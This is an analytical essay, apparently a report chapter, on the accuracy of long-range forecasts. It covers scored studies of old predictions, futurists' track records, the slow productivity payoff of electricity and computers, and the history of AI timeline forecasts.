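A single book such as *The Year 2000* may be unusually accurate or inaccurate, so several researchers have collected and scored forecasts from many sources. In the most systematic of these studies, about 35% of forecasts made 10 to 36 years ahead came true close to the predicted date. Other scorers have given well-known futurists success rates from 3% to about 50%. Much of this spread comes from how the scorers chose the forecasts and what they counted as correct.

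### 435 forecasts from 16 documents

Open Philanthropy commissioned the systematic study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), from the American consultancy Bryce Space and Technology. The study used forecasts of ten years or more from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, including United Nations population projections, NASA studies of space technology, a survey of experts and *The Year 2000*. Muehlhauser chose the documents, looking for authors who had worked hard on their forecasts, wrote for serious readers and knew that long-range forecasting was difficult, so the results describe fairly careful forecasts.

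The researchers found 761 forecasts that were specific enough to assess, but they had the time and data to check only 435. They counted statements with "will", "likely" or "probably" as predictions that something would happen, and left out those with only "may" or "could". A forecaster who was 65% sure therefore got the same score as one who was 99% sure.

A forecast succeeded if its predicted date was off by no more than 30% of the forecast's horizon. For example, a forecast made in 1990 of an event in 2000 had a ten-year horizon, so it succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. If the forecaster gave a range of dates, the event had to happen within that range. By these rules, 152 of the 435 forecasts (35%) succeeded.

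Success rates varied a good deal by forecasting method. The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

| Method | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 38 of 80 | 48% |
| Qualitative trends | 15 of 37 | 41% |
| Models | 41 of 109 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 40 of 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 10 of 61 | 16% |

By subject, the success rate was 41% for population, 40% for natural resources, 37% for technology, about 30% for energy and the environment, and 18% for the economy. The successes by subject add up to 147, five fewer than the total, so at least one of these rates is slightly too low. Even if all five missing successes were economic forecasts, the economy's rate would be 24%, still the lowest.

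### Why longer forecasts did as well as shorter ones

Forecasts for more than 20 years ahead succeeded about as often as forecasts for 10 years ahead, largely because the scoring rule allows larger errors at longer horizons. A 10-year forecast counts as a success if it is within 3 years, and a 30-year forecast if it is within 9. Under this rule, we would expect equal success rates if errors, measured in years, grow roughly in proportion to the horizon.

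A wider window is also easier to hit by luck. Mullins estimated how often a random guess would succeed by assuming that the event was equally likely to happen in any of 59 years. The window for a 10-year forecast covers 7 years, counting the predicted year, so a guess succeeds 7/59, or 12%, of the time. The window for a 30-year forecast covers 19 years, so a guess succeeds 32% of the time.

| Horizon | Successes | Success rate | Random guess |
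|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 16 of 47 | 34% | 12% |
| 11 to 20 years | 42 of 128 | 33% | 13 to 22% |
| More than 20 years | 94 of 260 | 36% | 23 to 38% |

So the 10-year forecasts did well compared with guessing, but the longest ones may have done no better than chance. An earlier technology-only study by the same consultancy did find that forecasts of more than ten years were less accurate than shorter ones.

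The statistical test doesn't support Mullins's conclusion that every method beats an uninformed guess. It could show only that a method was worse than guessing, and failing to show that doesn't mean the method was better. The experts' success rate was below the study's overall benchmark of 21%. That benchmark is also too low, because it averages over horizons of 1 to 36 years, although every forecast was for at least ten. With the study's actual mix of horizons, it would be about 25%.

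### Too early or too late

Mullins found that long-range forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. On average, events happened about one year before the predicted date, and the typical error in either direction was about six years.

These averages cover only the 236 forecasts whose events had happened, because an event that hasn't happened has no date to compare with the prediction. They exclude the other 187 forecasts in the statistical analysis. Some of those were never really about dates, but others were far too optimistic. In 1975, for example, NASA forecast that by 2000 it would be possible to build life-support systems that recycled everything for large crews in space. This still wasn't possible in 2018, so the forecast was at least 18 years too early.

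The finding is therefore a poor guide to whether AGI timelines are too early. It shows that forecasters were not consistently early or late about things that did happen, but a forecaster in 2026 doesn't know whether AGI will happen by any particular date.

### What lies behind the success rates

The forecasts for each method in the table came from only a few documents, which also differed in their subjects, dates and wording. The method is therefore confounded with these other factors, meaning that they vary together and we can't tell from the data which of them caused the result. So the table doesn't establish that forecasters should extend trends and ignore experts.

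The *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, which Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer published at RAND in 1964, supplied 60 of the 61 expert forecasts, including all ten successes. Gordon and Helmer used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questionnaires separately, see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. Many of the report's forecasts were as vague as its forecasts about a central data store and "high-IQ machines".

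Some of the survey's failures are also odd. The experts expected soldiers to have a lightweight, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984. Mullins's team decided that the bazooka, introduced in 1942, fitted the description, and scored the forecast as wrong by 42 years. The experts knew about bazookas, so they presumably meant something else. The 16% rate may reflect poor judgement, vague questions or an unsuitable scoring rule, and a single survey can't show how much each contributed.

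The success rate of forecasts based on quantitative trends is an average of very different results. Forecasts in NASA's *Outlook for Space* succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 43% in a United Nations study of urban and rural population and 20% in a United Nations study of agriculture. Knowing only that a document used quantitative trends therefore gives little idea of how far to trust it.

The low success rate of economic forecasts is harder to explain by forecasting method. About half of them used games and scenarios, and most of the rest used models. If they had succeeded at the average rates for their methods, about 35% would have come true, twice the actual rate. The scoring rule more likely explains part of the low rate, because it converts an error in a quantity into an error in years. If a population grows by 2% a year and a 20-year forecast is 5% too high, the population reaches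 the predicted figure two or three years late, well within the permitted six. If an economy grows by 3% a year and the forecast is 40% too high, output reaches the predicted figure 11 years late. Growth rates and unemployment don't rise steadily, so they may reach a predicted value early, late or never.

Some success rates are based on so few forecasts that they mean almost nothing. *The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows and colleagues for the Club of Rome, has a rate of 67%, but that is two successes out of three, so a 95% confidence interval for the underlying success rate runs from 9% to 99%. One of the book's forecasts was that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. It was about 370 that year and reached 380 around 2005, close enough to count as a success under the 30% rule.

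Those three forecasts also don't test the claim that made the book famous. Meadows and colleagues used a computer model to argue that if population, industry, pollution and resource use kept growing as before, the world would reach the limits to growth within a hundred years. Population and industrial capacity would then probably fall suddenly. Like Jevons's table of coal use, this is a conditional projection, and the hundred years don't end until 2072.

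Finally, the 435 forecasts are not independent. One report from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, supplied 76 of them. If that report was wrong about growth in the 1980s, many of its forecasts would fail together. The study's statistical tests treat the forecasts as independent, so they make differences between methods look more certain than they are.

### Scoring every forecast as a date

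Muehlhauser was disappointed with the study he had commissioned and advises against drawing major conclusions from it. His main complaint is that Mullins scored every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. Many of them were claims about what would be true in a given year, and the scoring produced strange results:

- A 1975 forecast described the antennas that three deep-space stations would have in 1985. The stations already had them in 1972, so the forecast counted as wrong by 13 years.
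- A 1978 forecast put the share of Canadian women in registered employment at 55.2% in 1990. The actual share was 58.5%, which is fairly close. But it had passed 55% in 1985, just outside the permitted window, so the forecast failed.
- Another forecast was that fusion would not be a significant source of energy in 2000. It has no date of arrival, so comparing it with a random guess about dates makes no sense.

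These examples suggest that 35% understates how often the forecasts were roughly right, at least for quantities. They don't show by how much, because the rule could also be generous. With a 33-year horizon, something predicted for 2000 could arrive in 2009 and still count. Albright's panel used a looser rule and a different selection of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts, and passed a somewhat larger share than Mullins did.

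The 35% is best read as the rate at which serious forecasters, mostly writing in the 1960s and 1970s, named a date and missed by no more than 30% of the forecast's horizon. That is specific enough to help set the width of an AGI forecast's interval, but it isn't the probability that any particular forecast will come true.

### Why such studies teach so little

Muehlhauser thinks three difficulties would remain even if old forecasts were precise and came with probabilities and a baseline.

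The forecasters had little reason to be accurate. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the best-known long-range studies ever went back to check their forecasts. Forecasters who don't expect to be checked may care more about being interesting or persuasive than about being right. Their record may therefore understate how accurate people could be if their reputations depended on it.

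It is also hard to learn why some forecasts were better than others. To find out whether trends beat expert opinion, a researcher would assign forecasters at random to use one or the other on the same questions, then wait at least ten years.

The last difficulty is that past forecasts may not be a good guide to present ones. The earlier forecasters worked on different questions, usually without training in calibration or knowledge of later research on forecasting, so their record could make present-day forecasts look less reliable than they are. On the other hand, researchers choose questions that have clear answers and often a base rate. Questions about AGI have neither, so the record could also make AGI forecasts look more reliable than they are. Muehlhauser doesn't claim to know which effect is larger.

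### Forecasts of nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

Philip Tetlock's work avoids several of these problems, because his forecasters gave probabilities on precise questions. Muehlhauser re-examined the scores from Tetlock's 2005 results, which are often cited as evidence that expert accuracy falls towards chance within five years, and found a smaller decline than he expected. The average gap between the experts' probabilities and the actual frequencies was about 15 percentage points for forecasts one or two years ahead and about 16 for forecasts mostly three to five years ahead. The share of the variation in outcomes that the experts predicted fell from about 16% to 13%.

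*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues) scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. Some forecasters specialised in the subject and the others were well-educated generalists. They gave the probability that each of about 20 countries or groups would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for 40 possible border changes and secessions. The last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022.

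The table gives Brier scores (lower is better) averaged over all three horizons. The false alarm rate is the share of forecasts above 50% where the event didn't happen.

| | Specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: Brier score | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Nuclear weapons: false alarms | 23% | 45% |
| Borders: Brier score | 0.097 | 0.092 |
| Borders: false alarms | 24% | 27% |

Specialists were clearly better than other forecasters at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons. They also beat a baseline that gave every country the true average rate of change, which nobody could have known in advance. Specialists in border disputes did no better than the others, although both groups beat the same kind of baseline. As the forecast horizon lengthened, error grew two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons.

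A plausible reason for the difference is that nuclear programmes take years and leave evidence that specialists can interpret, such as reactors and enrichment plants. Borders often change after a war or a government's collapse, and knowing a dispute's history may not help anyone predict when that will happen. Tetlock and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly.

The nuclear result depends on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea openly became nuclear powers in the period, so much of the specialists' advantage comes from rating two or three countries higher and the rest lower. Tetlock and colleagues point out that they chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and that the period was relatively calm. The forecasters spent only about a minute on each country and had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points, so 65% of their answers were zero.

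The study also tested whether forecasters understood how risk accumulates. If an event has a constant probability f in each period, its probability of happening at least once in T periods is 1 − (1 − f)^T. A 20% chance in five years implies 36% in ten years and 67% in 25. Most forecasters raised their probabilities with time, but by less than the formula implies when their five-year probability was 10% or more. The formula assumes a constant risk, which may be wrong for a technology that is getting closer. Still, someone who gives AGI a 20% chance within five years and 30% within 25 should be able to explain why the risk would fall so sharply after the first five years.

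The 1997 group also made some forecasts for a full century. On average, the nuclear specialists gave a 40% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat by 2097, and the others gave 42%. For the first 25 years, the averages were 11% and 18%. No such attack happened, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if one had. A good record on ordinary questions is therefore limited evidence about a rare, extreme event, especially one that experts consider less likely than other people do.

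### The dispute over futurists

In 2022, two attempts to score the kind of people who write books about the future of technology reached opposite conclusions, and both are directly relevant to AI. Neither of the studies above focuses on such people.

Holden Karnofsky wanted to answer the objection that past thinkers were so bad at prediction that nobody should take AI forecasts seriously. Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* recounts that Karnofsky commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to score predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He picked them because they were famous for their stories, so their fame shouldn't depend on accurate forecasts. Arb collected about a third of their nonfiction, extracted the predictions and gave each 2 points if clearly right, 1 if ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if clearly wrong.

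Nearly all the predictions were for at least 30 years ahead. Karnofsky reported that Asimov and Clarke got about half right and Heinlein about 35%. Asimov, for example, predicted in 1964 that by 2014 people would use their phone screens to study documents and read passages from books. Heinlein's successes were less impressive, since they included predicting that there would be no time travel. Karnofsky judged the overall record fine. *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022) similarly describes Arb's results as not great but not terrible.

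The programmer Dan Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that every one of them had a poor record. He also scored some people who were not professional futurists, choosing them from memory because he thought they had predicted well. They included Steve Yegge, a software engineer at Amazon and later Google.

| Forecaster | Predictions scored | Share right | Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
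| Isaac Asimov | Nonfiction | About 50% | Arb |
| Arthur C. Clarke | Nonfiction | About 50% | Arb |
| Robert Heinlein | Nonfiction | About 35% | Arb |
| Patrick Dixon | *Futurewise* (1998) | 10% | Luu |
| Ray Kurzweil | A list on Wikipedia | 7% | Luu |
| Michio Kaku | Part of *Visions* (1997) | 3% | Luu |
| Steve Yegge | An essay from 2004 | 50% | Luu |

Luu could not usefully score several others on the list. Alvin Toffler's and John Naisbitt's predictions were too vague, and most of Gerard O'Neill's were for 2081.

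### Why the scores differ

Both sets of scores could be accurate, since the two groups were made up of different people. Wikipedia's futurists were famous for their predictions, and they may have become famous by predicting dramatic changes, which usually don't happen on time. The science fiction writers had less need to impress anyone with their nonfiction. But they may not be typical either, since readers might have lost interest in authors whose ideas about the future soon looked silly.

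The scoring rules probably matter just as much. Luu gave Yegge 4.5 out of 9 (50%) for what he had literally written, but thought he would deserve 7 or 8 (78% or 89%) with credit for getting the general direction right. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis claimed that Kurzweil had been right 86% of the time, counting as correct 12 predictions that were a year or two off. Luu checked the same list and got 7%. Twelve near misses are too few to explain the gap, so the two men must have read the predictions very differently.

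Scorers also disagree when they use the same rule. Spicer had an AI model extract and score the predictions in one of Asimov's newspaper articles by Arb's method. The model found 15 predictions, while Arb had found 14. Ten matched, and seven of those received the same score, even though Spicer had adjusted the instructions to bring the scores closer to Arb's. An earlier model found between 6 and 17 predictions in the article on different runs. The success rate depends on how many predictions are counted, and it isn't obvious where one prediction ends and the next begins.

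None of the scores has a good baseline. The economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of the bets he has reported, mostly by betting against other people's extreme claims. His record shows good judgement about which claims are unrealistic, but he would rarely predict a major change before it was obvious. A low score can also hide some skill. Getting 7% of Kurzweil's predictions right would be impressive if informed people had given each a 2% chance, but terrible if they had given each a 30% chance. Arb rated the difficulty of each prediction, which helps, but did so decades later, when everyone knew what had happened.

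### What the scores imply for AI forecasts

Karnofsky argues that Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein guessed casually, whereas people who forecast transformative AI have surveyed researchers, written long reports and trained themselves in calibration. He thinks their forecasts should therefore be better, and that even a record like Heinlein's would justify taking them seriously.

The second part of this argument is stronger than the first. Governments and companies ought to prepare for an enormous change if the claim that it will happen has even a one in three chance of being right. But there is little evidence that extra effort improves long-range forecasts. Muehlhauser selected Mullins's documents partly for the effort behind them, and their success rate was about the same as Heinlein's. The scoring rules were too different for a fair comparison, but these results don't show that effort helped.

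A success rate across many predictions can't be applied directly to AGI, because it mixes safe predictions with bold ones, and a short AGI timeline is bold by most standards. Suppose a writer makes 50 safe predictions, of which 80% come true, and 50 bold ones, of which 20% come true. The overall rate is 50%, but a reader should give the writer's next bold prediction only a 20% chance.

According to the forum post *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, Luu draws a more pessimistic lesson, treating the futurists' record as evidence against the long-range predictions of longtermists, people who give great weight to the distant future. He argues that bad forecasters apply one or two big ideas to everything, know their subjects only superficially and don't study their mistakes. He is especially critical of assuming that exponential growth will continue. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy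 was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year. Luu puts the actual rate at 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, with no sign of acceleration.

This is a good reason to check the data and the mechanism behind any curve, but not to reject trends altogether. Quantitative trends had the best record of any large group in Mullins's study, even if confounding makes the reason unclear. Extrapolations of AI progress can also be too slow, since AI has recently advanced faster than Todd's extrapolation from March 2025 implied.

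Luu's evidence that deep knowledge leads to better predictions is weaker than his evidence that the futurists did badly. He acknowledges that he chose the successful forecasters because he remembered them as successful. Yegge was also predicting mostly 5 to 10 years ahead in his own industry, which is easier than predicting how society will change over several decades. Tetlock and colleagues offer a better test, since their specialists and generalists answered the same questions. In that test, specialist knowledge helped with one subject but not the other.

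Futurists may also be good at some parts of a forecast and bad at others. *Futurism's Track Record* reports the impression, from reading many old predictions, that futurists judge fairly well what will become technically possible but often expect it too soon, and that they predict social effects poorly. Kurzweil's prediction of self-driving cars by 2010 fits this pattern. Luu correctly counts it as a miss, but driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities. The prediction was useful for judging whether such cars were possible, but not for decisions that depended on the date, such as buying a taxi company's shares or planning a career.

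## How long electricity and computers took to raise productivity

A forecaster who knows that a technology works can still be decades wrong about when it will raise productivity. American manufacturers began driving machines with electric motors in about 1883, but their productivity did not surge until the 1920s. Businesses bought computers in large numbers in the 1970s and 1980s, but American productivity growth did not pick up until about 1995 and slowed again after about 2004. Economists now use both histories to predict how soon AI will affect output.

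Economists call electricity and computers general-purpose technologies, meaning that they have many uses, can be improved a great deal, and become more valuable when people combine them with other inventions. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, give this definition but worry about how many inventions now qualify. Published lists run from the waterwheel to the laser, and they doubt that there have been so many separate technological revolutions.

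### Electric motors in American factories

The best-known account, the economic historian Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), begins with the layout of factories before electricity. A single steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor, and belts carried the power down to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the drawbacks. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whatever order the work required. All the shafts turned all day even if few machines were running, and one breakdown could stop the whole factory.

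Manufacturers replaced this system in three stages:

- Line-shaft drive: an electric motor took the place of the steam engine, and everything else stayed as it was. At a Connecticut textile mill in 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms.
- Group drive: several motors each turned a short shaft for one group of machines. This arrangement remained popular until the 1920s.
- Unit drive: each machine had its own motor, so the factory needed no shafts at all.

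Most of the benefit came with unit drive, and energy savings were only a small part of it. Without heavy shafts overhead, manufacturers could build lighter, single-storey factories. They could arrange machines in the order of the work, which moved materials through faster, and alter one department without stopping the others.

The table combines Devine's productivity index with shares of factory power from David and Wright and from David's *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000).

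| Year | Electric share of factory power | Manufacturing output per hour (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | Under 0.5% | 127 |
| 1899 | About 5% | 146 |
| 1919 | Just over 50% | 187 |
| 1929 | Nearly 80% | 322 |

Output per hour grew by 1.2% a year between 1899 and 1919 and by 5.6% a year in the next decade. Total factor productivity growth is the output growth that more labour or capital can't explain. In manufacturing, it also rose, from less than 1% a year for about three decades to more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

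The delay was mostly rational. A manufacturer with a usable steam-powered factory would have lost money by scrapping it, so unit drive spread mainly as firms built new factories, many of them in the 1920s. Electricity was also expensive at first. Its real price fell by only 1.3% a year between 1892 and 1902, but by 10% a year between 1912 and 1920. Architects and engineers also had to learn, one site at a time, how to design a factory around the new motors.

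David calculated in 1990 that the spread of motors within factories accounted statistically for only about half of the acceleration in productivity in the 1920s. David and Wright add that mass immigration from Europe had ended, and that real industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers therefore had more reason to use workers efficiently and keep experienced ones. Ristuccia and Solomou examined the link again in *Electricity diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity* (2002), and in a later comparison of five countries they found no general productivity bonus from electrification. The 40-year delay is therefore one country's experience, and its length depended partly on a war and on immigration law.

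### The Solow paradox

In July 1987 Robert Solow, who had served on the automation commission of the 1960s, wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The remark became known as the Solow paradox. American total factor productivity grew about 1.4% a year from 1890 to 1966 but only 0.04% a year from 1966 to 1989, according to David's figures.

Triplett (1999), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, reviews the explanations economists offered. One was that computers were still too small a part of the economy to matter. Daniel Sichel estimated that between 1987 and 1993 the stock of computer hardware grew by 17% a year and earned about 0.9% of national output, while software grew by 15% and earned about 0.7%. Together they contributed 0.17 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.7, or about 0.26 percentage points a year, to growth. Their small share of output helps explain why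 computers added little to growth, but not why productivity growth had collapsed.

Another explanation was that statisticians missed some of the benefits. An airline that began taking bookings by telephone 24 hours a day gave its customers better service, but the output figures did not record the improvement.

David's explanation was that businesses were still at the group-drive stage. Many companies used personal computers as terminals for their old mainframes or to produce better-looking reports, without reorganising work. In 1990 computers provided about 14% of the services that American businesses got from their equipment. Electric motors had supplied 11% of factory power in 1904, so on this comparison the productivity surge was still to come.

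How closely the two technologies match depends on the measure. The electric share of factory power took 25 years to rise from about 0.5% to 38%, and computers made the same rise in about 18. David argued for comparing computers with the motors that drove machines on the factory floor, and on that basis both shares grew by about 26% a year. But only his computer figures, not those for motors, include improvements in quality, so the near-identical rates are weaker evidence of a match than they seem.

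### Forecasts during the computer boom

American output per hour grew about 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995, about 3% from 1995 to 2004, and about 1.5% again over the following 15 years. Few forecasters anticipated either the speedup or the slowdown.

Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, was early and mostly right when he told Congress in July 1996 that computers and telecommunications had fundamentally changed the American economy, in one of those "rare, perhaps once-in-a-century events". But in 1997 the economists Alan Blinder and Richard Quandt warned of a long transition with continuing growing pains. The consultant Michael Moynihan, quoted in The New York Review of Books, predicted that the "information superhighway" would be the greatest source of growth for two decades.

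In January 2000, about five years into the acceleration, David reported that even optimistic academic economists were waiting to see whether it would last. He expected a strong resurgence but warned that it was not guaranteed. The economists' caution was reasonable, because an ordinary boom can produce a few good years, and statisticians revise productivity figures for years afterwards.

DeLong (2002), in *Do We Have a "New" Macroeconomy?*, observed that the collapse of Internet shares had made claims about a "new economy" less strident. But US productivity was still growing quickly, and in 2004 the economists Dale Jorgenson, Mun Ho and Kevin Stiroh projected that it would grow 2.6% a year for the next decade. It actually grew about 1.5% a year. Productivity growth slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 rich countries, according to Syverson's (2022) lecture slides, *The Productivity J-Curve*.

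Computers raised productivity growth for only about a decade, whereas the high growth that began with electrification lasted until around 1970. A forecast of the computer's effects based on the electric motor would have been roughly right about the long delay but badly wrong about how long the gains would continue.

David calls the enthusiasts' usual mistake "technological presbyopia", or long-sightedness, because they see the distant future clearly but not the obstacles just ahead. When the benefits don't come as soon as expected, other people conclude that the technology was never worth much, which can be just as wrong.

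### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) offers a theory of why measured productivity may fall before it rises. To benefit from a general-purpose technology, firms must invest in assets such as new procedures, training and software. National accounts record much of this investment poorly or not at all, so firms seem to be using more labour and capital without producing more.

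Suppose a firm has 100 workers, each of whom makes goods worth one unit a year. The firm adopts a new technology, and for a year 10 of the workers redesign procedures and train the others. The firm makes only 90 units of goods that year, but it also creates new procedures worth 10 units. The next year all 100 workers make goods using the new procedures, and they produce 121 units. If the procedures contribute as much as 10 extra workers would, the firm is using 110 units of input.

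| | Goods | Unrecorded investment | Inputs, including procedures | Official productivity | Corrected productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Reorganising | 90 | 10 | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Afterwards | 121 | 0 | 110 | 121 | 110 |

Official productivity falls by 10% and then rises by 34%, while corrected productivity stays level and then rises by 10%. Official growth is too low during the investment and too high afterwards, which gives a graph of official productivity its J shape.

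Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the method to American data on computer hardware and software, and estimated that corrected total factor productivity was 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017. An earlier version, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), gives a gap of 11.3% for the end of 2004. Corrected productivity therefore grew about 0.3 percentage points a year faster than official productivity between those dates. American productivity growth slowed by more than a percentage point after 2004, so unrecorded investment can explain only a small part of the slowdown.

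The 2018 version also found small but growing effects from investment in AI. Forecasters should use this theory carefully, because both a valuable technology in its early years and a useless one would produce weak productivity figures. Telling them apart requires evidence that firms are reorganising and that the firms furthest ahead are already benefiting.

### How quickly technologies reach new countries

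The histories of electricity and computers cover one leading economy. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, and that they adopted newer technologies sooner. They inferred adoption dates from the shape of each country's usage curve, which is usually steep just after a technology arrives and flatter later.

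*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, extends this method to 31 technologies and finds an average lag of 41 years.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 years |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 years |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years |
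| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

Across all the technologies, the lag shrinks by about 1.1% with each year that invention comes later, or by two thirds over a century. That trend implies a lag of about eight years for a technology invented in 2022. The trend among technologies invented after 1990 implies a lag of less than two years.

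These figures probably exaggerate the acceleration. If a technology invented in 2009 takes 30 years to reach some countries, those countries can't yet appear in the data, so the averages for recent technologies leave out the slowest cases. The 4G figure also counts everyone who lives within range of a network, including people who don't use it. Solar power shows that a fairly recent invention can still spread slowly if it remains expensive for decades.

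Adoption lags also measure only the time until a technology arrives, which may be long before it has much economic effect. Personal computers reached the average country in the study in about 1987, the year of Solow's remark. Fink and colleagues find that developing economies use a technology only about half as intensively as advanced ones after adopting it. AI chatbots became available in most countries within months of their release, so the open question is how intensively and how well people will use them.

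### AI use and productivity in 2025 and 2026

People have adopted AI faster than they adopted personal computers or the Internet. In August 2025, a national survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 55% of American adults under 65 used generative AI, up from 45% a year earlier. About 37% used it for work. But workers spent only about 6% of all working hours using it, and they reported saving time equal to 1.6% of all working hours. If employers had turned all that time into extra output, productivity would have risen by about 1.6% in the nearly three years since ChatGPT appeared, or roughly half a percentage point a year.

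Estimates of use by firms vary much more. In the autumn of 2025 about 10% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they had recently used AI to produce goods or services. When the Bureau began asking about use in any part of the business, the share rose to 17–18%. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, put the share at around 70%. The Census survey includes many very small firms and covers only the previous two weeks, which probably explains much of the difference.

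More than 80% of the firms in the executives' survey said AI had affected neither their productivity nor their employment over the previous three years. This closely resembles Solow's 1987 observation, although executives may not notice a gain of 1 or 2%.

The national figures are more encouraging. In February 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that American productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice the average of the previous decade, and argued that the upward part of the J-curve had begun. One good year is weak evidence for that. Productivity also grew by more than 3% in both 2009 and 2010, as firms cut jobs and then recovered from a recession, and hardly grew at all in 2011. An effect of half a percentage point a year would take several years to stand out from such swings.

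### The case for slow diffusion

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They separate progress in AI methods from the later work of developing useful products, adopting them and making the wider changes needed for them to be productive. Rapid progress in methods need not speed up this later work. A model that does well on a medical exam may still be too unreliable for a hospital, which also has to test it, change its procedures and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that the number of users is a poor measure of how much people use AI.

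One reply is that AI needs much less new equipment than electricity did. AI companies must build data centres, but most of their customers already have computers and Internet connections and can start at once. They don't have to wait for a factory to wear out, which was one of the main causes of delay in David's account. Firms still have to reorganise, though, and David noted in 1990 that a firm's data and procedures don't wear out as buildings do. A firm may therefore never be forced to replace outdated procedures.

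*AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, notes that many doctors, lawyers and programmers began using chatbots at work without waiting for their institutions. This is good evidence that caution does not prevent early use, but factory owners also bought electric motors long before they redesigned their factories.

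The most important reply is that AI may help firms adopt it, a possibility Sarma and colleagues also raise. Unlike an electric motor, AI can do some of the work of reorganising a firm. It can already write software to connect the firm's systems, and AGI could by definition do nearly all the planning, programming and training required. AGI might also require less reorganisation, because a firm could assign it tasks much as it would a new remote employee. New firms could build their whole business around AGI and take customers from slower rivals.

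If firms are slow mainly because they lack skilled people to redesign their work, AGI could shorten the delay from decades to years. It would help much less where firms must wait for clinical trials, new laws, construction or customers' trust. Software companies face few of these obstacles and hospitals face most of them, so adding a single economy-wide adoption lag to a forecast date for AGI would give dates that are too late for some industries and too early for others.

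## The record of forecasts about AI

The delays with electricity and computers came after the technology worked. Forecasts about AI usually concern an earlier point, when machines first become able to do something. People have made such forecasts since 1950, and the first ones predicted dates that were far too early. Since about 2020, AI has more often beaten forecasts of its test results than fallen short of them, but driverless cars and household robots have still taken longer than predicted.

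In 1950 Alan Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer would fool an average questioner 30% of the time in five minutes of typed conversation. He expected the computer to have about a billion bits of memory, which is close to what an ordinary personal computer had in 2000. But no program could reliably pass his test until large language models did in about 2024, so his forecast was about 24 years too early. Herbert Simon's forecast that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years was off by even more.

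### Is AI always twenty years away?

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested the old joke that human-level AI is always about 20 years away. Two researchers had searched the literature since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint of a range, the date given a 50% probability if there was one, or the median expert's date from a survey.

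The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common, but 34% of the predictions labelled "expert" and 39% of the others were for 16 to 25 years ahead. The fifteen predictions that had already failed also tended to be for about that far ahead. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan, which is evidence against the rival theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives.

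Armstrong and Sotala misread a spreadsheet when they concluded that experts' predictions looked just like amateurs'. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the data had no column for expertise. The column Armstrong and Sotala used recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" or on something else, such as a model, so several people, including Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong compared the predictions again by type of predictor.

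| Predictor | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

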